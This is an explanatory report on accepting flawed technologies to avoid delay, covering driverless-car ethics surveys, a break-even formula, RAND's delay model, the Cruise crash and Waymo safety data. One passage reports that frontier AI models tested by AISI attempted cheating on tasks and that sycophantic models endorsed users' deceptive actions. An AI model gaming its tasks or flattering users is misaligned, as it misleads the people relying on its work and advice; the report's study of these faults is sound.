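# Accepting a less aligned system to avoid delaying a beneficial technology

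## What is the argument for accepting a less aligned system?

New technologies often come into use with a known moral or safety fault, and sometimes a better version seems achievable but would take longer. Writers on driverless cars, drug approval and the release of AI models have argued that people should then accept the faulty version, because the harm that continues while they wait is greater than the harm the fault will do. AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it behaves as people want it to, and the term needs some care when applied to driverless cars and drugs. Here, a less aligned system is one whose behaviour departs from what the people it affects would want on reflection, although informed people think a better version is achievable.

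A driverless car could crash far less often than human drivers do, but protect its passenger ahead of anyone on the street when it cannot avoid a crash. Both parts of this example have some basis in fact. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's future self-driving cars would put their occupants first: "Save the one in the car." According to Fortune (2016), he reasoned that crashes are too chaotic to predict, so the software should first protect the lives it controls most directly. The parent company, Daimler, soon disowned the remark. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler said von Hugo had been misquoted, denied having decided in favour of occupants and said that German law forbids such a choice.

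The low crash rate is much better documented. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison is the company's own, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The example combines Waymo's record with von Hugo's rule, and there is no evidence in the figures that Waymo's cars favour their passengers.

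Now suppose a regulator can admit this car today, or hold it back until engineers produce one that gives everyone's safety equal weight. The case for admitting it runs as follows:

1. The faulty version does less harm than the status quo.
2. Insisting on a better version delays adoption.
3. The harm that people suffer during the delay exceeds the extra harm the fault does while it lasts.
4. So people should accept the fault.

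The best-known version of this argument comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Their surveys suggested that people admire cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but do not want to buy one. They warned that a law requiring such cars could delay adoption so much that more people would die from the delay than the law would save. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, had already listed the same argument as the last of nine objections to research on the ethics of automated cars, and thought it perhaps the strongest.

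Showing that a new system is better than what it replaces, as its defenders often do, establishes only the first premise. A car can be far safer than human drivers and still be worth holding back if a better one is a month away and the first one would stay on the road for decades. The step from the third premise to the conclusion also needs an unstated moral principle, that one should choose whichever course does less harm in total. Goodall objects here that societies do not treat all deaths alike. They worry more about a nuclear meltdown than about traffic, and might refuse a net gain in safety that brought a particularly frightening risk with it. Goodall also argues, contrary to the second premise, that fixing the fault could speed adoption if the public will not trust cars that behave unacceptably.

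### What "less aligned" means in each field

A misaligned self-driving car has a flawed rule for distributing harm among people. The rule affects ordinary driving as well as crashes, because every manoeuvre near other people divides risk among them. For example, a car that passes close to a cyclist to stay clear of oncoming traffic shifts risk from its passenger to the cyclist.

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) wrote software that follows different rules for weighing risk and compared them. The software generates many possible paths for the next few moments. For each path, it calculates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. A "selfish" planner counts only the risk to the car. The fair planner scores each path on a weighted sum of the average risk to everyone,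 the inequality of risk between them and the worst harm anyone could suffer.

Across 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, the highest risks to the car itself were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were markedly lower under the fair one. Total harm to other road users in the simulated accidents was about the same under either planner, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. A passenger-first rule can therefore distribute risk in a plainly unfair way while causing few extra injuries, which matters for the arithmetic below.

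The comparison with drugs concerns the standard by which a regulator judges a drug, because a drug has no aims and so can't be misaligned in the way a planner can. Patients want to live longer or feel better. A regulator in a hurry may approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for those outcomes and is available sooner. The fault is the gap between the measurement and what patients want, since a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening anyone's life.

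Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who argue for faster approval distinguish two errors. A Type I error is approving a bad drug, and a Type II error is rejecting or delaying a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay hostile to the agency, argues that officials fear Type I errors too much because the victims are visible, whereas people who die waiting for a drug rarely learn that it would have saved them. It argues that if faster approval led to hundreds of deaths but saved thousands of lives, patients would be better off. The numbers are illustrative, but the third premise uses the same reasoning. The essay adds that Type I errors tend to correct themselves, since a bad drug leads to complaints, penalties and medical review. That claim is harder to defend for drugs approved on surrogate endpoints, because when a useless drug fails to prolong the life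 of a patient who was already dying of the disease, the family has little reason to suspect the drug.

For AI models, "aligned" has its original meaning, and the faults are dispositions that people did not want the models to have. One is cheating, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task was not meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. Rates vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, puts cheating at 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All three date from November 2026 and are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day.

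Another such fault is sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In the paper's experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. Fortune observed that the passenger-first car's rule would likewise make it more attractive to buyers. Competition between sellers is unlikely to remove a fault that customers like.

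### The break-even rule

Simple algebra shows what the two quantities compared in the third premise depend on. Let h0 be the baseline harm, meaning the yearly harm under the status quo, h1 the yearly harm with the faulty system in use, and h2 the yearly harm with the better version in use. Let D be the delay, in years, before the better version could launch, and L the fault's persistence, meaning the number of years the faulty version would stay in use if it launched now. Assume that L is at least as long as D, and that the better version ends up in use whether the faulty one launches now or not.

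During the first D years, launching now means harm of h1 a year, and waiting means h0. Launching therefore saves (h0 − h1) × D. Between year D and year L the advantage reverses, because those who waited now have the better version while those who launched are still living with the fault. That costs (h1 − h2) × (L − D). After year L the two courses are identical. So launching now does less harm if

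(h0 − h1) × D > (h1 − h2) × (L − D)

Suppose there are 100 deaths a year without the technology (h0), 50 with the system available now (h1), and 40 with a better version that is three years away (h2). Launching now prevents 50 deaths a year for three years, or 150 in total. After that, the fault causes 10 more deaths a year than the better version would have, so it takes 15 years to cancel out the 150 deaths prevented. The fault is therefore worth accepting if it lasts less than 18 years from launch. If the better version is only half a year away, launching now prevents 25 deaths, the fault cancels that out in two and a half years, and it is worth accepting only if it lasts less than three years.

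The same inequality can be written as L < D × (h0 − h2) / (h1 − h2). In the example the fraction equals six, so the inequality holds if the fault lasts less than six times as long as the delay. The table keeps h0 and h2 the same and shows that the result is very sensitive to h1.

| Yearly harm with the fault (h1) | Longest tolerable persistence if D = 3 years | If D = half a year |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90 years | 15 years |
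| 50 | 18 years | 3 years |
| 80 | 4.5 years | 9 months |

If the simulated accidents of Geisslinger and colleagues are any guide, a passenger-first car may belong near the top row.

Under this rule, an opponent of early launch who relies on total harm alone needs to explain why the fault would outlast the wait. If the better version replaced the faulty one on the day it was ready, L would equal D, the right-hand side would be zero, and launching now would be better whenever the faulty system was better than the status quo. The fault might last longer because owners keep the cars they have bought, or because a company that is already selling its product loses the motive to improve it.

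AI companies claim the reverse about L. Under iterative deployment, they release successive models to the public, find faults as people use them, and correct those faults in later versions. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this practice by arguing that developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and that people get the benefits in the meantime. If that is right, launching the faulty version helps produce the better one, and waiting could make D longer than it looks.

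Formal models of AI release include similar terms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight AI, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and subtracts from welfare a yearly loss from delay and the harm that accumulates before release. It also discounts the future, so later harm counts for less. Discounting favours an early launch because the benefits come first and the harm from the fault comes later. At 3% a year, the 18-year limit in the example becomes about 24 years. Whether anyone should discount deaths in this way is contested.

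### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats adoption as instant. Goodall cites an estimate that, even if every new vehicle sold in the United States were fully automated, replacing 90% of the fleet would take 30 years. If use of the faulty car grows in a straight line from nothing to the whole fleet over that period, an early launch prevents 7.5 deaths in the first three years instead of 150, because on average only one car in twenty has been replaced. Waiting also leads to more deaths over the following decades, because the whole process starts three years late, though there are fewer of these deaths if the later launch catches up. Slow turnover can also lengthen L, unless a software update can reach the cars already sold.

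No one knows the yearly harms exactly, either. In 2014 Goodall called the safety benefits of automation speculative, and calculated that a car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to give 99% confidence that it has fatal crashes less often than a human driver. Waymo's cars had travelled about 437 million kilometres without a driver through June 2026. That is plenty for comparing injuries, but the evidence on deaths alone is still limited. h2 is harder to know than h1 because it describes a system that nobody has yet put on the road.

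The rule does not cover catastrophe, because every term in it is a steady yearly amount and its derivation assumes that the better version eventually takes over. If a disaster kills everyone, there is no year L. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the argument at those stakes and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever is chosen.

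Finally, the rule adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Goodall reports an argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that a fall in total deaths could still be wrong if it came at the expense of one group, for instance if fewer people died in cars but more died on bicycles. The record so far is reassuring on this point, as Waymo counts 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. But a pedestrian who is safer than before may still object that a fairer car would have made them safer still. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that anyone who distributes risk on the road should consider three things that the inequality leaves out: how vulnerable each person is, whether they took on the risk voluntarily, and whether they consented to it.

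### The questions that decide the matter

The argument applies only if demanding a better system would delay adoption. Otherwise, D is zero. If there would be a delay, its cost depends on the baseline harm and on how quickly people would adopt the new system.

The verdict in the worked example could depend on whether the fault persists, even if the system is equally dangerous either way. It also matters whether anyone can undo the launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new safeguards. A developer can do this with a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

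And who consents? The passenger chooses the car and gains from its rule, while the cyclist in the next lane has chosen nothing.

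## Would requiring more ethical driverless cars slow their adoption?

The argument's second premise is that insisting on a better version delays adoption. For driverless cars, the best-known evidence comes from surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues published in *Science* in 2016.

### The six surveys

The researchers surveyed US residents online between June and November 2015, recruiting them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paying each one 25 cents. The six samples ranged from 182 to 451 people. Participants read about a driverless car that would kill someone whatever it did, and judged what it should do.

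In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also placed the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of people saved, and only 23% approved when it would save a single pedestrian.

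Participants were much less keen to buy the car they had praised. The third survey asked some participants to imagine riding with a family member. On a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it would protect the two of them, but 19 if it would sacrifice them both to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. Programming that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for cars participants would buy themselves.

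The researchers call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person gains by leaving the cooperation to others. Here, people would like other people's cars to minimise casualties but their own to protect its passengers. If both kinds were on sale, few people would buy the one that minimises casualties.

Governments often solve such problems by compelling people to comply. The researchers give the example of laws requiring children to be immunised before they start school, which some parents resist because they see a risk to their own child. The last two surveys therefore asked about regulating driverless cars. In the fifth, average support for a law enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 if the government did not regulate its programming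 and 21 if it required the car to minimise casualties.

This last gap is the basis for the researchers' warning that such a law could cost more lives than it saves.

### From stated intentions to delay

The figures of 59 and 21 are people's ratings of how likely they were to buy, so they do not imply that a law would cut sales by two-thirds. The researchers did not estimate how long any delay would last, and they had no sales to compare with the ratings because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015. The same participants answered both questions, just after imagining a crash in which the car might kill them or their child. Someone choosing a car to buy would also consider price and convenience, and might never think about such a crash.

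Suppose a driverless car cuts its passenger's risk of death by 80%, and a casualty-minimising rule adds back a fraction of 1%. Someone who rejects this car and keeps driving accepts a large risk to avoid a tiny one. People may well do this. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, reviews psychological research showing that people who dread an outcome pay little attention to how probable it is, which is why they fear plane crashes more than the risk justifies. But dread of an unfamiliar technology could fade with use. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their result described opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

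Despite these objections, requiring more ethical cars would plausibly slow their adoption, but the size of the effect is unknown. The size matters because so many deaths are at stake.

### How much delay would a fairer rule justify?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640. The agency will revise the figure slightly in early 2027. If driverless cars replaced all human driving and cut deaths by 80%, they would save about 29,300 lives a year, or 80 a day.

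Suppose that a requirement not to favour passengers would save a further 30 lives a year, and that without it the fault would persist for 20 years. The requirement would then save 600 lives. At 80 lives a day, a delay of seven and a half days would lose as many lives. By the break-even rule, a legislator should drop the requirement if they expect it to delay adoption by more than about a week.

The 30 lives are purely illustrative, and the result moves a long way when the assumptions change:

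| Cut in road deaths at full adoption | Lives the rule saves each year | Persistence of the fault without the rule | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 20 years | 7.5 days |
| 20% | 30 | 20 years | 30 days |
| 80% | 300 | 20 years | 75 days |
| 80% | 30 | 2 years | 18 hours |

The number of lives the rule saves is the hardest to estimate. If the rule affects only crashes in which the car must choose between its passenger and several pedestrians, 30 a year could be too high. If it also governs how much room the car routinely gives cyclists, it could save more, although in the simulations in the previous section, total harm differed little between a selfish planner and a fair one.

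US traffic deaths are also falling. They were 6.7% lower in 2025 than in 2024, even though Americans drove slightly more, and NHTSA estimates that deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were 4.3% lower than in the same quarter of 2025. If human driving keeps getting safer, fewer people will die because of each day of delay.

The calculation also treats adoption as instant. Because cars are replaced slowly, as described earlier, the roughly 560 deaths from a week's delay would be spread over decades, and most would never occur if buyers caught up after a slow start.

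A law that puts buyers off might reduce adoption permanently as well as delay it. On the same figures, each 1% of driving that humans still do results in about 293 more deaths a year. A rule that saves 30 lives a year therefore does more harm than good if it deters more than about one in a thousand would-be adopters. This threshold is low enough to make the researchers' worry seem reasonable even if the surveys greatly exaggerate people's reluctance.

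The rule could also increase adoption. By the same arithmetic, if fixing the fault attracted one extra adopter in a thousand, the rule would save roughly twice as many lives. Any effect on adoption is likely to be much larger than the rule's direct effect on crashes, so knowing whether a fairer car would deter people or attract them is crucial.

### Can a law require fairness without losing buyers?

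Feess and Muehlheusser's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) models a regulator with two conflicting aims. The regulator wants driverless cars to do as little harm as possible once a crash is unavoidable, but also wants people to switch to them, because they crash less often. People switch more readily if the car favours them, so the regulator has to set a rather high level of passenger protection. Economists call this outcome "second-best", meaning the best available given how people behave, though worse than if they had willingly bought cars that minimise harm.

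This supports accepting the fault, but only as much of it as adoption requires. In the model, that amount depends on how much drivers care about other people, how reluctant they are to adopt, and how much safer the cars are than human drivers. According to the 2022 working-paper version, a larger safety advantage can either raise or lower the best level of passenger protection. This may be because each new adopter of a safer car saves more lives, which could justify more favouritism, but a much safer car also gives selfish people a good reason to buy it without any favouritism.

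Philosophers and lawyers have mostly argued about who should choose the rule. Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory ethics setting, the same in every car, that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic. They think this is in everyone's considered interest, even though some cars would sometimes sacrifice their own passengers. For example, a town's residents might all spend as much time walking as riding, and each unavoidable crash might force a choice between one passenger and five pedestrians. Five people die in each crash if all cars protect their passengers, but only one dies if all cars minimise casualties, so minimising casualties cuts everyone's risk to a fifth. Yet each resident would be safer still if only their own car switched to protecting its passenger. If residents are free to switch, they all will, and they will all face the higher risk.

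The example explains why a person might vote for a law and still wish to be exempt from it. It does not answer the objection about delay, because a mandatory setting binds only people who use driverless cars. Unless the law also bans human driving, anyone who dislikes the setting can keep their old car, as Bonnefon and colleagues feared people would.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would let the passenger set a dial, running from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, that weighs the passenger's life against other people's. The two weights add up to one. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

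For example, suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill the pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's probability of death were 0.7, going straight would have a weighted risk of only 0.28, so the car would not swerve, although a car that weighted both lives equally still would.

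Contissa and colleagues suggest that the knob could improve acceptance, since people could have a car that reflects their own convictions. It would also make passengers answerable for the choice. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. But they recognise that the settings need a limit. If a passenger valued their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. They leave courts or regulators to decide how much selfishness the law should allow. Any such limit is a mandatory rule, though a weaker one than strict impartiality, and it might deter fewer buyers.

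*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both proposals and argues that cars should have no ethics settings at all. Buyers would then have no rule about sacrificing passengers to object to. But even without an explicit rule, the software has to control how close the car passes to a cyclist, so it would still distribute risk, in a way nobody had chosen.

Legislators could also require safer behaviour without mentioning sacrifice. Gill describes a 2020 report for the European Commission, co-written by Bonnefon, that recommends managing risk continuously. Under its proposal, whatever a car does in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the report's main ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash. The 2015 surveys did not test a requirement like this. They asked about a car that would kill its owner, which is probably the least attractive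 form a fairness law could take.

Liability law is another way to make cars safer, and its design also affects how quickly people adopt them. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modelled a single manufacturer that decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what to charge, and fitted the model to the US car market. Strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays for harm even if it took proper care, made cars safer in the long run but reduced early investment in safety and slowed adoption. Liability for negligence alone encouraged early investment without making the cars less safe later. In this model, then, whether a demand for safety slows adoption depends on the liability rule.

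### What potential buyers care about

Gill found that, of ten problems with driverless cars, potential buyers thought the most important to solve was whether the car should harm its passenger or a pedestrian. Many engineers and some philosophers think attention to such dilemmas is misplaced, because these crashes are extremely rare and a car could hardly recognise one in time. In the main study, 1,006 Americans read about the technology's benefits and problems, then divided 100 points among the ten problems according to how important it was to solve each before they would adopt a driverless car. The dilemma received an average of 13.8 points, compared with 12.1 for bad weather, 11.4 for recognising objects and 8.2 for data privacy. In a second study, 672 Canadian business students judged the same dilemma to be the riskiest of the ten issues.

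The lead is smaller than the paper's title might suggest. An equal division would have given each problem ten points, and the four technical problems together received 43. Participants had just read a description of the dilemma, so the study can't show how many would have thought of it unprompted. Of the ten problems, only the importance of this dilemma helped to predict who was less willing to buy, which gives the delay argument some support. But this is a correlation, and people who already distrust driverless cars may simply find the dilemma a good way to express that distrust.

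Gill also asked which solution people wanted, since importance ratings do not show this. Participants chose whether a car should protect passengers, protect pedestrians or give neither priority. They were more likely to put passengers first in a car for their own use than in driverless cars in general, as the 2015 surveys would suggest. Gill then tried three ways of closing this gap, none of which worked: telling people that most others had not put passengers first, making "no priority" the default setting, and saying that their choice would be publicly visible.

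The quarter of participants most interested in buying a driverless car were the most inclined to put passengers first, and they wanted the same for other people's cars. They would presumably make up most of the early buyers. If so, a strict fairness law would deter buyers most at the start, when losing them would do the most harm to a new product.

Gill also expects real crashes to matter, and mentions the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The crash increased public fear, and Uber eventually gave up its self-driving programme. However, the crash was a technical failure in which the car did not detect the pedestrian. It involved no choice between lives, and the victim was outside the car.

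### Robotaxis and the Cruise crash

The 2015 surveys asked people about buying driverless cars. So far, the fully driverless cars on American streets have mostly been robotaxis, which companies own and passengers hire by the trip. A robotaxi passenger does not choose the car's rule and may never learn what it is. This may not change what people want. In Gill's study, participants who imagined renting a car put passengers first about as often as those who imagined buying one. But a robotaxi company must satisfy regulators to be allowed to operate, and those regulators answer to pedestrians as well as passengers.

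*Whose Life Should Your Car Save?*, an essay by the researchers behind the 2015 surveys, published by the Toulouse School of Economics, describes both pressures on carmakers, which risk alienating the public if their cars seem unethical and alienating buyers if their cars seem frightening. The surveys measured buyers' reactions. The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), gives some idea of how the public might react.

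Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in 2022. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the company had planned to operate in more than a dozen cities in 2024. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. According to Cruise, the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact.

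It is sensible for a car to pull out of traffic after a minor bump, but nobody would want it to do so with a person trapped beneath it. In this report's terms that behavior is a fault, though nobody had knowingly accepted it. California had accepted a driverless service whose remaining faults would appear in use.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers left (Michigan Public, 2024). In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis (GM, 2024). The service never recovered from the suspension, and the sacrifice that the 2015 participants feared played no part in its failure.

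The fault was only partly to blame for this. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department gave two reasons for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety data about them. The second reason concerns the company's conduct after the crash. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. They relied on a video to inform officials of the dragging and did not mention it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

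The law firm called the suspension self-inflicted and described a "profound loss of public and governmental trust". It found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but it was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. If Cruise had described the dragging frankly on the first day, it might have faced a recall and a shorter suspension.

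The link between the crash and the closure fourteen months later is also uncertain. GM's announcement did not mention the crash, and cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. A company with a clean safety record might have made the same decision. But Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the business as "costly and full of reputational pitfalls", and more than a year without a normal service can't have helped Cruise compete.

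Even so, the break-even rule assumes that a faulty system, once launched, stays in use until a better one replaces it, whereas Cruise's launch was reversed. If a fault leads regulators to withdraw a system, the lives it would have saved are lost as well. A company that spent a few extra months finding the fault before launch could therefore get its system into lasting use sooner. Any argument for launching early should account for the chance of withdrawal.

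The size of that setback depends on whether the damage spreads to other companies. In this case, it was limited. KQED reports that the suspension applied only to Cruise, and Waymo, its rival in San Francisco, kept its permit. By the time GM withdrew, Waymo was expanding into more cities. The fault ended Cruise's service, but passengers who might have hired a Cruise car could often hire a Waymo instead. Cities that only Cruise had planned to enter had to wait longer.

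## How many lives does waiting for safer driverless cars cost?

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency NHTSA, warned against waiting for perfect driverless cars and asked how many people might die because of the wait. Kalra and Groves, researchers at the American policy research institute RAND, tried to answer that question with a computer model in *The Enemy of Good* (2017).

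Kalra and Groves compared a permissive policy, which lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, with two strict policies, which make people wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Their model adds up road deaths year by year under each policy. It needs assumptions about how much people drive, how quickly human driving gets safer, how fast buyers switch, how safe driverless cars are at launch and later, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they have. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), they stress that the model predicts none of these things. Users supply their own guesses, and the model calculates the deaths that would follow.

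The researchers examined 500 scenarios. The permissive policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two examples. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive only in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000.

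### Why the early launch wins

In the first example, cars are 90% safer by 2035, but in the second, cars that safe do not reach the road until 2040. Waiting therefore never puts a safer car on the road than an early launch would have by the same date. Under the break-even rule, an early launch can do worse than waiting only if the fault lasts longer than the delay. Here the fault, a car that crashes almost as often as a person does, lasts 15 years, and the delay lasts 20. Waiting's only remaining advantage is that people adopt the safer car more quickly.

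Kalra and Groves assumed that driverless cars would improve faster once they were widely used. The software improves with experience of different roads and weather, and in 2017 developers had only small test fleets with safety drivers at the wheel. Selling the cars widely would give the software far more experience. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might save about as many lives if the cars could improve rapidly without wide use, but they thought such rapid improvement implausible.

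A rough reconstruction of the two examples shows how much depends on the assumption. It assumes that adoption rises in a straight line to 80% of miles and stays there, and that 54,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars. That number was chosen so that the late launch saves 580,000 lives, as in RAND's example. It is higher than today's toll, but in RAND's example Americans drive more each year and more of them die. With the same number, the early launch saves 1.1 million lives, which also matches RAND's result. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

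| Launch date and safety of the cars | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020 at 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 1.1 million |
| 2020 at 10% safer, rising to 90% only by 2070 | 810,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 130,000 |
| 2040 at 90% safer | 580,000 |
| 2030 at 90% safer | 970,000 |
| 2026 at 90% safer | 1.1 million |

An early launch still saves more lives than waiting if the cars improve very slowly, because 20 extra years of adoption prevent many deaths. If the cars never improve, launching early saves far fewer lives than waiting. And if developers could have built the safer car by 2026 through testing alone, waiting for it would have led to almost no additional deaths.

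### The risk of a backlash

Adoption only rises in both of RAND's examples. Kalra acknowledged that a crash could interrupt it, even if the car was relatively safe, and that a halt to the industry might cause "the greatest loss of life over time". Kalra thought the right standard for launch was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the model's results suggest.

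Cars that are only 10% safer are especially exposed to this risk. Based on today's death rate, if such cars did 1% of American driving, about 330 people a year would die in crashes involving them and about 37 would be saved. As with drug approval, people would see the deaths but not the lives saved. If the cars were 90% safer, about 37 people would die and about 330 would be saved.

If an early launch might provoke a permanent ban almost at once, and waiting until 2040 would remove that risk completely, then on RAND's totals waiting saves more lives only if the chance of a ban is above 47%. A temporary halt would do much less damage, since cars that went back on sale before 2040 would still be ahead of cars that had waited. The Cruise suspension was far short of a national ban, since it closed one company's service and left its rival's running. But Cruise had a small fleet, and nobody knows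 how the public would react to hundreds of deaths a year.

RAND disclosed that while Kalra was working on the study, her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier been an engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. RAND says that neither her spouse nor those companies influenced the work. Reviewers checked the study before publication, and RAND paid for it from donations and its own income. RAND also published an interactive version of the model that lets readers replace the assumptions with their own.

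### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Groves were writing, nobody could hail a driverless taxi. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its results can now be used to partly check their assumptions.

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in about 183 such crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. They were in three serious or fatal crashes, compared with 58 expected, which is the 95% reduction mentioned earlier.

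Nobody observes those 1,024 human crashes directly. Waymo estimates them in several steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, along with the miles people drive there, and leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.
2. It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that nobody reports 32% of injury crashes to the police.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.
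4. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, whoever was at fault, and includes injuries to anyone involved.

Each step involves some judgement, but the result does not depend on any single one. For example, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed analysis using this method, by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the analysis found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

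Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes in that group with police records of human drivers' crashes, without adjusting for crashes that people fail to report. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that injured someone.

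The choice of benchmark matters a lot, even within a single city. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Much of the gap is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. On the IIHS figures, Waymo still has 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds.

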